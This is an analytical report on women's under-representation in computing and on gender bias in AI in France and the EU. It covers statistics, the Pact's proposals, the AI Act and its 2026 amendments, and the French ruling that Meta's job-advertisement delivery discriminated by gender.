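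Collet's book *Les oubliées du numérique* reviews the usual strategies for bringing women into computing, according to a reading note from Numeum (2023), the French digital industry's trade body. It argues that "painting tech pink" to appeal to girls limits their scientific ambitions. Fighting stereotypes is indispensable but does not make them disappear, and the effectiveness of role models is hard to measure. Collet would rather change how institutions interest women in computing, recruit them and integrate them. She considers temporary quotas a useful addition.

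History supports her view that institutions matter. In *Histoire de la masculinisation d'une science*, the computer scientist Xavier Leroy recounts that women's share of computing graduates in the United States climbed to 37% in 1984 and then fell. He links the fall to the personal computer, which drew large numbers of men into the field. Collet (2021) cites Penang in Malaysia, where women made up 65% of computing students and seven out of ten professors. Girls' abilities can hardly explain these differences. Hiring can also work against women who have already done everything outreach encourages. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) found in *Decoding Gender Bias* that personal interaction plays an important part in biased evaluations in the technology industry.

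The French trial weakens one of Collet's points, because Breda and colleagues measured the effect of role models and found it positive. But the unintended change in students' beliefs supports her doubts about campaigns against stereotypes, and the visits mainly helped girls who were already doing well by the system's existing standard.

Collet's position is closer to the Pact's than the objection suggests. *Les oubliées du numérique* (Kaufmann, 2019), a blog post named after Collet's book, reproduces a newspaper interview in which she herself calls for teacher training, coding lessons for girls, and reminders of women's discoveries in computing. The Pact calls for training schools to reconsider age limits and diploma requirements, and for governments to make public support for AI conditional on equality. Its success stories are about schools that changed their own recruitment or teaching.

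Bernheim and Vincent may differ from Collet on quotas. Their article in Hommes & Libertés ends with the hope that society will use its diversity to drive innovation and creativity rather than treat it as a quota to fill. A year later they contributed to a programme with a 50% target. A target without penalties isn't a quota, so the two positions are compatible, but neither text makes clear whether they would support a binding rule. Collet's case for quotas is reasonable, particularly for committees, where qualified women are easier to find. For university courses, her case rests more on argument than on evidence, since Simplon and INSA Lyon are encouraging examples rather than trials.

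### Have the numbers improved?

Bernheim and Vincent's figures on the shortage of women in AI are now several years old. More recent figures are often higher, but they rarely measure the same thing.

| Share of women among | In Bernheim and Vincent's texts | In other sources |
|---|---|---|
| University computing students | 10% | 16% of bachelor's students (2018), 23% of master's students (2022) |
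| Computing and communication students at engineering schools | 11% | Under 10% at some specialised computing schools |
| Digital workers | 12%, without marketing and communication | 16% of technical jobs (2020), 19% of the information and communication technology industry (2023) |
| Winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing | 3 of 65 | 3 of 77 |

The figure for technical jobs comes from Pierre-Brossolette and colleagues, and the other figures in the last column come from Leroy. The estimate of 16% for bachelor's students is for 2018, before Bernheim and Vincent published their 10%, so at least part of that difference must come from how people count. Their slides also present the 11% as the share of women engineers who choose computing, which is a different statistic. The Pact gives 12% both for employees in AI and for technical jobs in the whole digital sector. These inconsistencies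 make the figures useless for measuring progress, though they don't undermine the claim that women are scarce.

Where women's share of the field has been measured consistently over time, it has changed slowly. Women held 24% of permanent academic posts in computing at French universities in 2022, about two points more than in 2012. Leroy sees no sign that the gender imbalance among students is shrinking.

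High schools are a particular worry. Girls made up 47% of the old science track in 2015/16. A 2018 reform replaced the tracks with separate subjects, making it easier for students to drop some sciences and keep others. By autumn 2022, girls made up 40.6% of students in the maths option, 14.6% in computing and 13.6% in engineering, according to an Assemblée nationale report of proceedings.

In May 2025 the French education ministry launched "Filles et maths" (girls and maths), a plan that includes training teachers to recognise gender stereotypes. The school figures from 2022 predate the plan, so they can serve only as a baseline for it. Students now choose these subjects at the end of their first year of high school. The role-model visits made no difference at that stage, but girls were almost half of the science track at the time of that trial, and the visits worked only where there were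 few girls. Girls make up less than 15% of computing students, so the same visits might have more effect today.

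## How do the proposals compare with French and European policy?

Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament, published a French national report on AI and its social effects in March 2018, before Bernheim and Vincent's book appeared. The Pact credits Villani with the idea of a national ethics committee for digital technology, which France created in December 2019. It also tells research bodies to follow his report's advice on inclusion, transparency and responsibility. Villani had also suggested that developers assess their systems for discrimination, and that France aim for women to make up 40% of students on digital courses by 2020.

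In April 2019, a month after the book came out, a group of 52 experts advising the European Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines for AI. The Pact lists the experts' criteria as human autonomy, robustness and safety, transparency, non-discrimination, data governance, and social and environmental well-being. It leaves out accountability. The omission is odd because the guidelines cover audits under accountability, and the Pact calls for audits everywhere.

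### What the Pact asks of governments

The Pact's requests to politicians mostly concern data and money. It calls for every public initiative to collect separate data for women and men, and for governments to publish representative datasets that anyone can use. Publicly funded AI programmes would have to build in equality from the design stage. Companies would have to respect equality to get public help, such as the Île-de-France region's "AI pack". Scholarships would help laboratories recruit women as doctoral students, and public bodies would include the "fair AI" label in their calls for tender.

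Public money is a good way to influence suppliers, because they have to produce the evidence and a ministry can refuse to buy an algorithm without understanding it. But the Pact doesn't define what respecting equality would involve. Either a gender-balanced board or a product well tested for bias might qualify a company, so a government would have to decide which it wanted before it could reject a supplier.

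The Pact asks governments to enforce the laws they already have on equality and digital transparency. It says these rules are recent and need additions, but it does not ask for a special law on algorithmic bias. On liability, it asks only for research into whether responsibility for a sexist algorithm lies with the designer, the supplier of the data, or the organisation that misused it.

### The case against a special law

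The Institut Montaigne, a privately funded French think tank, published *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P* in 2020, the same year as the Pact. It based the report on about 40 interviews and explicitly rejected both a law on algorithmic bias covering all sectors and systematic checks by the state.

The Institut Montaigne argued against a special law on algorithmic bias, first because France already bans discrimination on 25 grounds, including sex, and the ban covers software as well as people. It argued that because there was so little experience of algorithmic bias, a special law could block innovation without solving the underlying problem. Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, had shown that organisations use personal data far too widely for any authority to inspect it all in advance, and the institute expected the same problem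 with state checks on algorithms. It also feared that heavy restrictions would leave France dependent on American and Chinese technology and deprive people of a useful tool, since an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone and its results can be measured.

The Institut Montaigne preferred to train engineers, diversify teams and test algorithms for bias the way drug companies test for side effects. It wanted stricter requirements for algorithms that can restrict access to a job or a bank account. Organisations using them would have to disclose the data and goals, and people would have a right to appeal. A third party or the state could carry out audits.

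The number of algorithms is a convincing reason not to inspect every one, but it is a weak reason not to inspect hiring tools. The Institut Montaigne comes close to conceding this by proposing extra requirements for high-impact systems. It is right about what existing law covers, but that law is hard to enforce because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program was involved, let alone how it treated other applicants. The institute itself calls the application of existing law to algorithms imperfect and difficult.

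Its proposals are closer to the Pact's than they first appear, since both include training, tests, labels, audits and mixed teams. The Pact goes further by attaching conditions to public money and setting a 50% target for women in strategic bodies.

### Influence or resemblance?

Bernheim and Vincent's proposals reached policymakers. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, hosts their slides and the Pact on its website. The minister Cédric O backed the Pact at its launch and set out a vision of "ethical, inclusive, egalitarian" AI, but ActuIA mentions no promise of funding or legislation. In March 2024 the Laboratoire de l'Égalité took part in an event at the French parliament.

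These contacts show that the authors and their association had an audience, but not that they changed a rule. An institution can host a document without adopting it, and a minister's speech commits a government to very little. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it could draw on its own experts' guidelines and on years of research into biased systems, including Buolamwini's. Similar wording could therefore come from shared sources. Establishing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a citation in a preparatory document or testimony from someone who drafted the text.

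### The AI Act, remedy by remedy

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and assessing people's creditworthiness. A tool like Amazon's or a credit model like the Apple Card's would fall under the Act if a company used it in the EU today.

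| Remedy | Closest rule in the AI Act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Correct biased data | Article 10: look for bias in the data and reduce it | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Fill gaps in the data | Article 10: use sufficiently representative data | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Compare results for women and men | Article 13: tell users how the system performs for particular groups | Compulsory for high-risk systems, but only "when appropriate" |
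| Audit and label | Conformity assessment and CE marking | Compulsory for high-risk systems, but usually a self-assessment for hiring tools |
| Train people who work with AI | Article 4: AI literacy | Weakened in 2026 |
| Build mixed teams | Article 95: codes of conduct | Voluntary |
| Recommend as many women as men | None | None |
| Make public money conditional on equality | None | None |

Article 10 is the closest match. It requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This partly answers the question of responsibility raised in the Pact, because the provider can't simply blame whoever supplied the data. The employer that uses the tool has separate duties.

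However, like the Pact, Article 10 does not specify which fairness criterion to use. It also deals mainly with data, so an employer that rewards the longest unbroken careers could have flawless records and still rank mothers lower. Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, would have to cover that case.

The AI Act's CE marking is a weaker label than the one the Pact wants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines CE marking as a marking by which a provider indicates that its system meets the requirements. Providers of hiring tools normally make that judgement themselves, without an outside body. A buyer would be wise to ask for the test results as well, because vendors' own claims can be unreliable.

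Mixed teams appear only in Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct that can cover inclusive and diverse development teams and harm to gender equality. Bernheim and Vincent would presumably want more. But the programmer experiment traced most bias to the training data, so it makes sense for a law on product safety to put data first. Equal access to jobs in AI is a matter for employment and education policy.

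Campaigners could also find the Act's reporting rule useful. Providers of high-risk systems have to report any "serious incident", a term that covers deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count.

### What changed in July 2026

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 10 will therefore apply to recruitment software almost nine years after Bernheim and Vincent published their book.

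The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process specially protected personal data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Omnibus extends this permission to providers and users of all AI systems and models. This change should help auditors. The Commission had also wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Parliament and the member states restored the stricter test. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the final rule in the same way.

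The new exception has limited relevance to gender because the Act takes its definition of specially protected data from Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not sex or gender. A company that wants to compare a tool's results for women and men still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but not the exception. It would need the exception to find out whether the tool treats Black women worse than white women, the kind of gap that Buolamwini and Gebru exposed in face analysis.

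The Institut Montaigne had proposed something similar in 2020 under the name "active fairness". An algorithm can use proxies for gender, such as purchases of women's skincare, so the institute wanted testers to collect protected information, but only from a sample of users and only to measure bias. Testers would first have to file an impact assessment with the CNIL, France's data-protection authority. The EU has now adopted much the same principle, though the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from.

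Training fared worse. Article 4 had required organisations to make sure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. According to BILL, a legislative tracker that summarised the Omnibus in June, shortly before its adoption, the change replaces this duty with encouragement from the Commission and member states. The duty never mentioned gender, but it would have given employers a reason to run the kind of course the Pact wants.

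The Omnibus also added new prohibitions, including a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban protects women from people who abuse AI, a different problem from the bias that Bernheim and Vincent describe.

France can act before December 2027. Article 2 of the Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. Parliament could require employers to compare a hiring tool's results for women and men, or a union could negotiate such a check.

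### Facebook's job advertisements

Existing equality law can also be used sooner, as a case against Facebook shows. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on the platform in the UK without targeting them by sex, and Facebook's system for "optimisation for ad delivery" chose the audience.

| Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
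| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |

Assuming equal numbers of women and men were available to see the mechanic advertisement, a man was 24 times as likely as a woman to be shown it. A woman who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it, so even a perfectly fair CV filter wouldn't help her.

Campaigners repeated the test in France and the Netherlands with similar results, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview, Bannor says the campaigners took vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, and checked after about a week who had seen them. They then complained to the equality bodies and data-protection authorities in both countries. One of the French complainants was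 Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers that had also contributed to the Pact.

On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the independent French authority that deals with discrimination, found against Facebook's parent company, Meta. The decision, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, says that the job ads system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". It calls this indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The finding did not require proof that Meta intended to discriminate.

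European law makes such cases easier to bring. Training slides from ERA (2026), the Academy of European Law, discuss the AI Act alongside the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment at work. The directive bans direct and indirect discrimination in access to jobs. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. Campaigners can therefore begin with a system's results, without seeing its code. Bernheim and Vincent recommend the same comparison of outcomes, though in these cases outsiders carried it out.

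The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes that the Institute relied on Dutch equal-treatment law, which derives partly from EU law. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that gender, age, interests and location were among the data points its algorithm used. The Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

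The French decision gave Meta Ireland and Facebook France three months to make sure that job advertisements reach people without discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling, according to the Reuters report *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The deadline passed in early 2026, and Anadolu Ajansı's account from a year after the decision mentions no further step by either side.

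Meta could reject it because the authority's decisions aren't binding. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the authority can order an organisation that ignores a recommendation to act by a set date. If that fails, it can publish a special report naming the organisation. It can also give its analysis to a court, as it did in 120 of its 268 decisions in 2025. A court ruling would bind Meta, but somebody would have to sue first.

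The AI Act could eventually add binding duties, since Annex III lists targeted job advertisements. But the Act classifies a system partly by its intended purpose, defined as the use the provider specifies. Meta might argue that it built its delivery system for advertisements in general. That argument would be hard to sustain for a service that knowingly handles job advertisements, but regulators haven't had to answer it yet.

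### Other developments in 2026

In a June opinion on the design of digital services, France's national human rights commission (CNCDH, 2026) treats gender-based violence and discrimination as a systemic risk and calls for services to protect human rights from the design stage. Bernheim and Vincent also argue for acting from the design stage, but the commission's subject is much broader than biased algorithms, and its opinions are advisory.

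The Council of Europe, which earlier hosted proposals, has since written rules. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires countries that join to respect equality, including gender equality, throughout an AI system's life. A separate Council of Europe publication examines algorithmic discrimination in public administration in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. This focus is useful because people cannot switch tax offices the way they can switch job sites.

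Some bias may be deliberate, as alleged in a French case from October 2026. In Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026), former employees accuse a start-up in Alsace of using AI to develop recruitment software that excluded women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it. If the accusation is true, better data and awareness training would have made little difference, because the software's makers intended the exclusion. An outside audit might have caught it, and French law already prohibits the practice.
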